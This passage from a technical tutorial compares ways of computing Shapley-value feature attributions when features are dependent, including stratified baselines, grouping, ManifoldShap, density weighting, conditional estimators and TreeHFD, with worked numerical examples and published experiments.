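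Even if we know the causal direction, we must still choose whether to give more credit to root causes or immediate causes. Frye and colleagues point out that we can also place effects before their causes in the ordering, which favors immediate causes. If X1 causes X2, this reversed order gives −1.20 and −1.60, the same values that the usual order gives if X2 causes X1.

Heskes and colleagues compared explanations of predicted bicycle rentals in Washington for a day in October and one in December, both at about 13 degrees and with similar predictions. Marginal values gave almost the same explanation for both days, crediting mainly the temperature, although 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to the season, the root cause. Heskes and colleagues' symmetric values were in between.

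### A free choice of baseline

The shift doesn't have to lead to the overall mean. Rozenfeld writes ξ for the common baseline and leaves its value open, so that the attributions add up to the prediction minus ξ. For the explicand (−2, 0), with X2 as the cause, some possible choices are:

| ξ | Value | φ1 | φ2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the explicand's own stratum | −0.80 | −1.20 | 0 | −1.20 |
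| Overall mean | 0.80 | −1.20 | −1.60 | −2.80 |
| Mean of the other stratum | 2.39 | −1.20 | −3.19 | −4.39 |
| Prediction for a chosen row, (1, 1) | 3 | −1.20 | −3.80 | −5.00 |

If we use the overall mean, the attributions explain why this prediction differs from the average one, as usual. If we use the mean of the other stratum, they explain why it differs from a typical prediction on the right. The attributions match asymmetric Shapley values only when we use the overall mean.

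Hwang and colleagues note that new background data also change the value function, but changing ξ is cruder because it adds the same constant to one feature's attribution for every explicand and leaves the other features' attributions unchanged. In the last two rows of the table, φ1 still compares X1 with the other negative values, even though the question is now about a row or group with positive ones. The choice of baseline can also change which feature seems more important. X2's attribution is zero with the first baseline and larger than X1's with the other three. Rozenfeld warns that an extreme value of ξ can badly distort an attribution.

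### The French motor insurance data

Rozenfeld tested the method on a public dataset of about 680,000 French motor liability policies. Actuaries often use this dataset to model how frequently drivers make claims. Its features include the driver's age and bonus-malus level, a rating from 50 to 230 based on the driver's claims history. Lower ratings are better.

Richman and Wüthrich (2023), in *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP*, explain why age and bonus-malus level are closely linked. Drivers enter the scheme at 100. Each year without an accident lowers the level by 5%, and an accident raises it, so reaching 50 takes at least ten years. A 20-year-old therefore can't have a level of 50, while most drivers over 35 are close to it. Marginal averaging ignores this link and regularly combines an age of 20 with a level of 50.

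Rozenfeld left out population density, which was almost a duplicate of the area code, and trained boosted trees on 80% of the data. The model was a Poisson regression, the standard choice for counts such as claims, and the attributions explained the logarithm of the predicted claim frequency. From the remaining data, Rozenfeld drew 50 policies for each age from 18 to 80 (3,150 in total) and explained each one twice. The standard calculation used ordinary marginal averaging, while the stratified one took its background rows only from training policies with a driver of the same age. Rozenfeld then added the difference between each age's baseline and the overall baseline to age's attribution, on the grounds that age obviously affects bonus-malus and not the reverse.

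The attributions of the other features hardly changed, but those of age and bonus-malus did:

- **Bonus-malus:** The stratified attributions were higher than the standard ones for older drivers and lower for younger ones. At levels near 50, the standard attributions didn't vary with age at all, whereas the stratified ones varied strongly.
- **Age:** The two methods roughly agreed for very young drivers. Between 30 and 40, the standard method gave age a negative attribution that the stratified method didn't, and for older drivers the stratified attributions were smaller.

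The stratified attribution tended to be higher for older drivers at every bonus-malus level. Rozenfeld takes this as a sign of a strong interaction between age and bonus-malus that the standard method had obscured, but the pattern would also appear in a model with no interaction.

Suppose each bonus-malus point adds 0.01 to the log frequency at every age, and the average level is 95 among 20-year-olds, 55 among 50-year-olds and 60 overall. The attributions of bonus-malus would then be:

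| Bonus-malus level | Standard, any age | Stratified, age 20 | Stratified, age 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.10 | −0.45 | −0.05 |
| 100 | +0.40 | +0.05 | +0.45 |

The stratified attribution is higher for the older driver in both rows only because the method compares each driver with others of the same age. A level of 100 is normal at age 20 but bad at age 50. The standard attributions of Rozenfeld's model varied with age at some higher levels, so the model probably contains some interaction, but we can't tell from the stratified plot how strong it is.

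The same comparison explains a few very low stratified attributions for very young drivers with a bonus-malus level of 50. Rozenfeld suggests that these drivers may be extremely safe or their records may be wrong. An error is more likely, because under the scheme's rules safe driving isn't enough to reach level 50 at that age. Richman and Wüthrich also attribute some impossibly low levels among 18-year-olds to data errors. The stratified method made these rows easy to spot, though a simple check of age against bonus-malus level would find them too.

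The test shows that the two methods disagree where we would expect them to. It doesn't show that the stratified attributions are closer to the truth, because no one knows the correct attributions for this model. Some of the disagreement would remain even if the model extrapolated perfectly, because each method compares a driver with a different group of people.

### One network for all the conditional averages

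Richman and Wüthrich had already used these data to argue for conditional Shapley values. Their method doesn't require strata or a causal direction, but it requires a second model.

They first trained a neural network to predict claim frequency, then trained another to estimate the conditional v for every coalition at once. It relies on the fact that the conditional average is the best guess of the full prediction, in squared error, from the held features alone. A network that learns to guess the full prediction from rows with some features masked therefore learns the conditional averages. Each row entered the training data three times:

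- with all its features, and the first network's prediction as the target;
- with every feature masked, and the mean prediction as the target;
- with each feature masked at random with probability ½, and again the first network's prediction as the target.

The second network predicted new data as well as the first when all the features were available. When only age was available, its estimates closely followed the observed claim frequency at each age. Coalitions of several features are harder to check this way because few policies share the same values for all of them.

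For a driver whose age and bonus-malus level were outside the problematic region, the marginal and conditional attributions were similar. For a 20-year-old, marginal averaging gave bonus-malus a large attribution that depended on how the network extrapolated to levels young drivers can't have. Richman and Wüthrich clearly prefer the conditional attributions in such cases.

They also approximated the network with boosted trees and explained the trees with TreeSHAP. In plots of 1,000 policies, the trees' attributions for age and bonus-malus looked much like the network's marginal attributions and unlike its conditional ones. This suggests that the choice between marginal and conditional averages mattered more here than the difference in how the two models extrapolate, although the plots could look similar even if the attributions for a few young drivers differed greatly.

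We can't directly compare the attributions from the two studies, because they explain different models. Rozenfeld's method also always puts age first, whereas conditional Shapley values average over all orders of the features. Richman and Wüthrich measured how much each feature reduced the prediction error when they added the features one at a time. Age reduced the error by 0.89% when it came first but by 0.65% when it came after bonus-malus. The order therefore changes age's contribution by about a quarter, at least for this measure of overall importance.

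### More than two features

Rozenfeld claims the equivalence with causal Shapley values only for the simple spline, and hopes it will lead to a way to estimate them for harder problems without conditional averaging. If we split the data by a feature A, with one stratum for each of its values, the mean prediction in a stratum is E[f(X) | A = a]. Its shift from the overall mean prediction is the attribution A receives when it is added before all the other features. So if A comes first in the causal order, its stratified attribution always equals its asymmetric Shapley value, however many features there are.

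Within a stratum, the method still uses marginal averaging for the other features, which equals conditional averaging only if those features are independent of each other there. If we added an unrelated feature to the running example and split the data by it, X1 and X2 would keep their marginal attributions of −3.40 and +0.60, which would still rely on impossible inputs. In the insurance test, the other correlations were fairly small only because Rozenfeld had left out population density. With density in the model, averaging over background rows of the same age would still combine city area codes with village densities.

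Splitting by more features removes more of these combinations but leaves fewer rows in each stratum. Rozenfeld had about 540,000 training policies, or more than 8,000 per age on average. Splitting by the 22 regions as well would leave an average of about 390 in each stratum, and adding the 11 vehicle brands would leave about 36. The strata for very young drivers, where the method matters most, would be much smaller than average. Any sampling error in a stratum's baseline would also directly change the attribution of the feature that receives the shift.

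An algorithm can choose the regions instead. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) split the data step by step, choosing each split to reduce the disagreement between two explanation methods as much as possible. They prove that, within a region, marginal and conditional explanations differ only because of the remaining dependence between features. On bicycle rental data, they compared marginal and conditional curves of each feature's effect, which are simpler than Shapley values. After three levels of splits, which produce at most eight regions, 11 to 16% of the original disagreement remained, depending on the model. They warn that the method may need many regions when effects change smoothly. Bonus-malus changes gradually with age, so a few broad age groups would probably leave some unrealistic combinations in the insurance data.

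The method's main practical advantage is that it works with ordinary SHAP software, since the user only has to filter the background data. Rozenfeld also emphasizes that it avoids the computation needed for conditional averaging, but this argument has become weaker. *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) describes software for R and Python that estimates conditional averages. The R version also computes asymmetric and causal Shapley values when the user supplies the causal information. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) shows that in some settings, exact asymmetric values take only polynomial time to compute even though ordinary Shapley values are intractable. In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation for symmetric causal values by skipping interventions that the causal graph makes redundant.

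All of these causal methods need information that the model and its training data usually can't provide. Age almost certainly affects bonus-malus, but the shift in the insurance test also includes every other way in which 20-year-olds' policies differ from the average policy, such as the cars they drive and the regions they live in. Attributing the whole shift to age assumes that age comes before those features too. Frye and colleagues' method can use partial knowledge, for example by requiring only that age comes before bonus-malus and leaving the other orders open. The stratified method can't do this, because it attributes the whole shift to one feature.

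It also has no rule for two features that are dependent only because of a hidden common cause. On causal grounds, neither feature should get the shift in this case. Heskes and colleagues show that their causal Shapley values then equal the marginal ones, which for the spline are again −3.40 and +0.60.

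## Grouping features, restricting evaluations and estimating conditional averages

Unlike stratification, the remedies in this section don't require us to know which feature causes the other. They change either the players or the inputs that enter the average, and each has its own drawbacks.

### One player for dependent features

The simplest remedy is to have X1 and X2 always join a coalition together, so that marginal averaging never combines one row's X1 with another row's X2. The running example then has a single player, which gets the whole difference between the prediction and the mean, −2.80. This holds for the spline and for all the finely split trees, because the calculation uses only real rows. However, it no longer shows how the −2.80 divides between X1 and X2.

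Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that, with more features, grouped marginal and grouped conditional values are equal if the groups are independent. Marginal averaging removes only the dependence between the features held fixed and those averaged over, which is already absent when the groups are independent. The stability bound for conditional values then also applies to the marginal values, so two models with similar predictions must have similar grouped attributions. If the groups are nearly independent, the two kinds of values are nearly equal.

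Grouping has to happen before the calculation. Adding up ordinary marginal values afterwards removes the problem only in special cases, such as when the model is additive across the groups. Suppose a third feature, X3, is independent of the other two, equals 0 or 2 with equal probability, and multiplies the old output. For the explicand (−2, 0, 2) the prediction is −4 and the mean is still 0.80, so the attributions must sum to −4.80:

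| | X1 and X2 together | X3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spline, values added afterwards | −3.73 | −1.07 |
| Tree that splits on X2 first, values added afterwards | −4.16 | −0.63 |
| Either model, X1 and X2 as one player | −4.20 | −0.60 |

In the first two rows, some coalitions contain X1 but not X2. The model's outputs for impossible inputs affect even the attribution of X3, which is not part of the dependence.

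Grouping also saves computation, because twenty features have about a million coalitions but five groups have only 32. However, changing the groups means recalculating the Shapley values, and the grouped values don't help us calculate values for single features.

The Owen value, from game theory, divides a group's share among its members by applying the Shapley formula first to the groups and then within each group. This leaves the group totals unchanged, so they remain stable, but the division within a group still separates dependent features. If X1 and X2 form the only group, the Owen value is the ordinary Shapley value, and marginal averaging again gives −3.40 and +0.60 for the spline.

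Correlation can miss dependence between features, so Miroshnikov and colleagues find the groups by clustering features with the maximal information coefficient, which also detects curved relationships. They tested it on seven simulated features in three independent groups. The first group contained a variable and noisy versions of its square, its sine and half its value. The second contained the two coordinates of a noisy circle, and the third was a single feature. With the same cutoff for both measures, the information coefficient recovered all three groups, while correlation joined only the variable and its half.

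Grouping worked well in the experiments with trained models. Without grouping, the two kinds of boosted trees differed about twice as much in their attributions of the two dependent features as in their predictions. With the two features as one player, the attributions differed by 0.052, compared with 0.09 for the predictions. In the experiment with five training sets, ungrouped attributions were up to 0.682 away from those of the true function, while grouped attributions were between 0.026 and 0.044 away. The grouped distances were smaller than the distances in predictions, which were at least 0.056.

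The groups in these simulations were independent by design. In real data, nearly all features may depend on each other, leaving only a few large groups that may not tell people much. Grouping is most useful when the features in a group describe the same thing. In the credit example, a notice could give "income" as the reason, with an attribution of −2.80, and applicants would not need a separate figure for the cutoff.

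### Leaving out the impossible inputs

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes a method called ManifoldShap that keeps the features separate. It pastes values together as marginal averaging does but then averages only over the inputs that fall in a chosen region Z:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | (x_S, X_rest) is in Z].

To estimate this, we paste as usual, discard the inputs outside Z, and average the model's outputs for the rest. Z can be the region where the data density exceeds some threshold, or the smallest region that contains, say, 99.9% of the data. We can also define Z using a classifier that separates real rows from pasted ones.

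The definition requires Z to be an open set that contains the explicand, and for every coalition the pasted inputs must land in Z with positive probability. The running example meets these conditions if Z is the exact support without its endpoint at X1 = 0. If we hold X1 at −2, half the pasted inputs are (−2, 0) and half are (−2, 1). We discard the (−2, 1) inputs, so v({1}) = −2. If we hold X2 at 0, we discard the inputs with positive X1, and the mean prediction for the rest is v({2}) = −0.80. These are the conditional values of v, so all models that agree on the real rows get the conditional attributions, −2.00 for X1 and −0.80 for X2.

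The second condition fails for two features on an exact circle, because no pasted pair would lie on it. We would have to widen the circle into a ring, and the result would depend partly on the model's outputs in the ring.

ManifoldShap matches conditional averaging here because X1 and X2 depend on each other only through which combinations are possible. It usually gives a different answer. Take the two normal features with correlation 0.85 and the model that returns X1, which Taufiq and colleagues altered outside a region with 99.9% of the data. If Z is the corresponding ellipse, the attributions at the point (1, 1) are:

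| | Original model: φ1, φ2 | Altered model: φ1, φ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.06, 0.94 |
| ManifoldShap | 0.87, 0.13 | 0.87, 0.13 |
| Conditional | 0.57, 0.43 | 0.57, 0.43 |

ManifoldShap's values stay much closer to the original marginal values than those from conditional averaging do, and the alteration doesn't affect them. Taufiq and colleagues prove that if two models differ by at most δ inside Z, each v(S) differs by at most δ, however much the models differ outside Z. They also prove that, among value functions that average the model's outputs and are robust in this way, ManifoldShap uses the distribution closest to that of marginal averaging.

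In the ManifoldShap paper's test, the alteration still raised the share of points at which ManifoldShap ranked X2 first. By the paper's theorem, this couldn't happen if the method's region excluded every altered input, so the rise presumably comes from errors in estimating the region.

They also tried the method on records of 6,172 criminal defendants and on crime data for US communities. Inside the region estimated to contain realistic inputs, their classifier used only race (in the crime data, the white share of the population). Outside it, the classifier used only two synthetic columns correlated with race. Marginal and conditional values both ranked a synthetic column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most of the 500 test points and never ranked a synthetic column first. The test favoured ManifoldShap, because the experimenters altered the classifier on the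 same kind of inputs that ManifoldShap excludes, whereas an auditor wouldn't know where a developer had altered a model.

The method gives up some of the properties that make marginal values attractive:

- A feature the model ignores can get a nonzero attribution. The tree that splits only on X1 gives X2 an attribution of −0.80. To guarantee zero, Z must be a box, with a range for each feature that doesn't depend on the others.
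- Two features that the model treats alike can get different attributions at equal values, unless the region and the data density are symmetric in them too.
- The attributions sum to the prediction minus the mean prediction within Z, which can differ from the overall mean.

Taufiq and colleagues defend the first of these. They argue that an attribution of zero would be misleading because a model that returns f inside Z and 0 outside it makes the same predictions as f on Z, yet depends on every feature that helps define Z. This is close to the usual argument for conditional values, so people who reject conditional values for crediting unused features should have the same doubts about ManifoldShap.

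A larger region brings the values closer to marginal Shapley values but includes more poorly supported outputs, while a smaller one can leave few pasted inputs to average. With five dependent pairs like X1 and X2, a coalition that holds one feature from each pair keeps only one background row in 32, or about 31 out of 1,000.

### Weighting outputs by density

Joint Baseline Shapley, the density-weighting proposal from Yeh and colleagues, has no sharp boundary. It compares the explicand with one baseline row x′ and multiplies each output by the data density p at that input:

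v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest) × p(x_S, x′_rest).

A second version averages this over many baselines. Yeh and colleagues list conditions that a value function should meet and prove that only this one meets them all. The conditions extend familiar axioms to the density. For instance, a feature counts as a dummy only if it is irrelevant to both the model and the density. A robustness condition requires that if a change in the model's output, multiplied by the density, never exceeds ε, then v changes by at most a fixed multiple of ε.

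In the running example, let the baseline be (1, 1). The normal density is 0.242 at 1 and 0.054 at −2, and the two mixed inputs have density zero. The four values are therefore

- v(∅) = 3 × 0.242 = 0.73
- v({1}) = −6 × 0 = 0
- v({2}) = 1 × 0 = 0
- v({1,2}) = −2 × 0.054 = −0.11.

Each feature gets an attribution of −0.42. The spline's output of −6 no longer affects the attributions, but the method replaces it with 0, which does affect them. Adding 10 to every output of the model doesn't change any feature's effect and wouldn't change ordinary Shapley values, but here it changes both attributions to −1.36.

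The method has this problem because it explains the product of the model and the density. Taufiq and colleagues give an extreme example with two independent standard normal features and the model exp(x1²/2). The density contains the factor exp(−x1²/2), which cancels the model, so the product depends only on X2. The version of the method that averages over baselines therefore gives X1 an attribution of zero everywhere, even though X1 is the only feature the model uses.

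Weighting by the density does make attributions more robust. In the census test that reduced the marginal and conditional attributions of sex, the density-weighted one hardly changed. The density is also easier to estimate than a separate conditional distribution for every coalition. One can train a classifier to separate real rows from artificial ones and convert its output into a density. But errors in this estimate directly affect every term, whereas ManifoldShap only requires determining whether an input is inside the region. ManifoldShap is the better choice for explaining a prediction rather than a prediction times a density.

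### Estimating the conditional averages

Conditional Shapley values do not need a region or a density weight, but it is difficult to estimate the mean prediction for every coalition from a limited number of rows.

Exact matching fails when features are continuous. If no other row shares any of the explicand's values, fixing even one feature leaves only the explicand, so v(S) equals the explicand's prediction for every coalition except the empty one. Every feature then gets the same attribution, regardless of the model.

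Aas and colleagues proposed several ways around this. One fits a multivariate normal distribution to the features and samples from its conditional distributions. Another gives more weight to background rows whose held features are close to the explicand's. The first works well if the features are roughly normal, but a wrong distribution can bring back the inputs we wanted to avoid. If we fit a normal distribution to the running example and hold X1 at −2, it predicts an X2 of about −0.30, although X2 can only be 0 or 1. The spline then extrapolates in X2, v({1}) becomes −0.81 instead of −2, and the attributions become −1.40 and −1.39 instead of −2.00 and −0.80. A normal distribution is clearly wrong for a binary feature, but less obvious mistakes have the same kind of effect.

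Frye and colleagues developed two methods that are more flexible. The first trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each row into a short code and generates rows from such codes. A second network learns to predict the code from the held features alone, so the system can generate plausible complete rows for any coalition. We run the model on these rows and average the outputs. The second method trains a network to predict the model's output from rows with some features masked, without generating rows, like the network that Richman and Wüthrich used for the insurance data.

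Frye and colleagues compared the methods by measuring how far each estimate of v(S) was from the model's full prediction on test rows. The next table gives the mean squared errors. The marginal column gives the error from using the marginal average as an estimate of the conditional one.

| Data | Marginal | Generated rows | Direct prediction | Exact conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug survey | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
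| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

Even a perfect estimate has a positive error, because the held features don't fully determine the prediction. In the drug survey, which has only ten yes/no features, exact matching works and gives this minimum error as 0.0436. A method's error above the minimum is the mean squared error of its v(S). The typical error in v(S) is therefore about 0.14 for marginal averaging, 0.10 for generated rows and 0.02 for direct prediction, on the scale of a predicted probability. For the other datasets, we know which method is best but not how accurate it is.

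Direct prediction also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations, and its results varied less between training runs. But it requires a new network for every new model, whereas one row generator can serve many models trained on the same data.

Better estimates can change the conclusions. The abalone data contain four weights and three lengths, all closely correlated. When Frye and colleagues calculated each feature's average contribution to accuracy, marginal averaging gave one feature a large negative value, suggesting that the model would be more accurate without it. Their conditional estimates were all positive.

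Yeh and colleagues object that direct prediction doesn't estimate the conditional average, because a network flexible enough to reach the lowest possible training error reproduces the exact-match estimate and its faults. They are right about training error, but such a network would predict new rows badly. Frye and colleagues chose their settings by the error on held-out rows, and on the drug survey the result was close to the exact values. The objection is therefore a good reason to report the held-out error. Yeh and colleagues also point out that the autoencoder's generated rows need not keep the explicand's held values, which may help explain its larger errors.

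The average error can be low even when estimates for unusual explicands are bad, because few rows resemble them. Users of the shapr package can compare its estimators by the same held-out error.

### Decomposing a tree ensemble under the data's distribution

For tree models, Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, divides the model into main effects and interactions without calculating v(S) for each coalition. The decomposition has the same form as the one we used for the spline, but different conditions determine its components. Each main effect must average zero over the data. The interaction must average zero among rows that share a value of X1, and also among rows that share a value of X2. These averages use the real joint distribution, and the conditions prevent the interaction from including a main effect.

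The algorithm, TreeHFD, treats each tree separately. It combines the tree's cuts on each feature into a grid. Every component is constant within a cell, so the conditions become a least-squares problem with one unknown per cell and component. TreeHFD leaves cells without data out of this problem, then gives each one the value of the largest neighbouring cell that has data.

We can solve the problem by hand for the tree with four equally filled leaves. Its cuts on X1 at −0.67 and 0.67 and its split on X2 form six cells, two of which are empty. The conditions force the interaction to be zero in the other four. In the middle interval of X1, both values of X2 occur, and the outputs are −0.32 and 0.97. The difference, 1.30 before rounding, must be the effect of X2, so X2 = 0 gets half of it with a negative sign. For the explicand (−2, 0), where this tree predicts −1.27, the three methods give:

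| Method | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −0.83 | −1.24 |
| Conditional | −1.27 | −0.80 |
| TreeHFD | −1.42 | −0.65 |

Like conditional averaging, TreeHFD gets these numbers without using the outputs in the empty cells. Bénard proves that it also gives zero to features that a tree ignores, as marginal averaging does.

For the five finely split trees, TreeHFD attributes the whole −2.80 to X1 and nothing to X2. The middle interval shrinks to a few rows on either side of zero, where the outputs are almost equal, so X2 seems to have no effect. This reasonably describes a line that bends without a jump, but it makes the division between X1 and X2 depend on those few rows. If noise raises the leaf just above zero by 1, X2's attribution in the tree that splits on X2 first changes from 0 to −0.50, twice the change that the same error caused in its marginal value.

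If a tree uses X2 and also cuts X1 exactly at zero, the split between main effects isn't unique. Every interval of X1 then contains only one value of X2, so we can move any amount from one main effect to the other. Bénard's uniqueness theorem for the underlying decomposition doesn't cover the running example, because it assumes that every combination of values within a box has positive density. Bénard argues that the tree version doesn't need this assumption because every leaf contains data, but the grid is finer than the leaves and can have empty cells. TreeHFD is therefore better justified when combinations are rare than when they are impossible.

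In a simulation, Bénard used six normal features with correlations of 0.5 and the outcome sin(2πX1) + X1X2 + X3X4 plus noise. For an XGBoost model trained on 5,000 rows, TreeHFD estimated the true main effects with mean squared errors of at most 0.02 and the two interactions with errors of 0.04. XGBoost's TreeSHAP had errors of up to 0.23 for the main effects and 0.35 for the interactions. This comparison favours TreeHFD, since TreeSHAP isn't designed to estimate these components. Surprisingly, most of TreeSHAP's components were closer to the decomposition TreeHFD estimates than to the ones that marginal or conditional Shapley values imply.

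On nine real datasets, TreeHFD's main effects and pairwise interactions explained at least 97% of the variance in the model's output. Its components changed less between neighbouring points than TreeSHAP's. On California house prices, TreeHFD's curve for longitude showed a clear peak at San Francisco that was largely absent from TreeSHAP's curve.

The running time grows linearly with the number of rows but, when there are many features, exponentially with tree depth. The method therefore suits boosted models, which usually have shallow trees. Random forests need pruning first, and in the simulation their errors reached 0.15 for a main effect and 0.29 for an interaction.

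### Checks before trusting an attribution

Someone who already has marginal Shapley values can find out fairly cheaply whether they need any of these remedies.

We first measure how far the pasted inputs are from the data. We save the inputs on which the model runs, then train a classifier to separate them from real rows, as for ManifoldShap. The classifier's accuracy alone can be misleading. In the running example, a quarter of the inputs from random coalitions are impossible, but the rest look exactly like real rows, so even the best possible classifier would be right only 62.5% of the time on a balanced sample. It is better to choose a cutoff on the classifier's score that flags about 1% of held-out real rows, then report the share of pasted inputs it flags for each explicand.

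We should also look at the model's outputs for the flagged inputs. An output of −6 from the spline stands out because a real row would need an X1 of −6 to produce it. But a tree's output for an impossible input is always the value of some leaf, so it never looks extreme. A more reliable test is to recalculate the attributions without the flagged inputs. For X2 in the spline, the attribution would change from +0.60 to −0.80, so we shouldn't report the +0.60 as a fact about the data.

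Next, we can retrain the model and compare attributions on the same explicands and background rows. If two models' attributions differ much more than their predictions, dependence between features is the likely cause, as in the earlier experiments. If grouping the dependent features brings the ratio of attribution distance to prediction distance below 1, the grouped values are safer to report.

The comparison should include more than one type of model. Miroshnikov and colleagues warn that attributions may be stable among neural networks and among trees, yet differ between the two. In the running example, a hundred splines would all give +0.60 because they extrapolate along the same straight line.

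A published attribution needs enough detail for someone else to recalculate it. Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions have meaning only relative to the assumptions behind them, and propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use them. For Shapley values, the two most important details are the value function and the background data, including the number of rows and how the analyst chose them. The software version and the scale of the model's output also matter. An analyst who groups features should also report the groups, one who restricts evaluations should report the region and how they estimated it, and one who estimates conditional averages should report the held-out error of those estimates.
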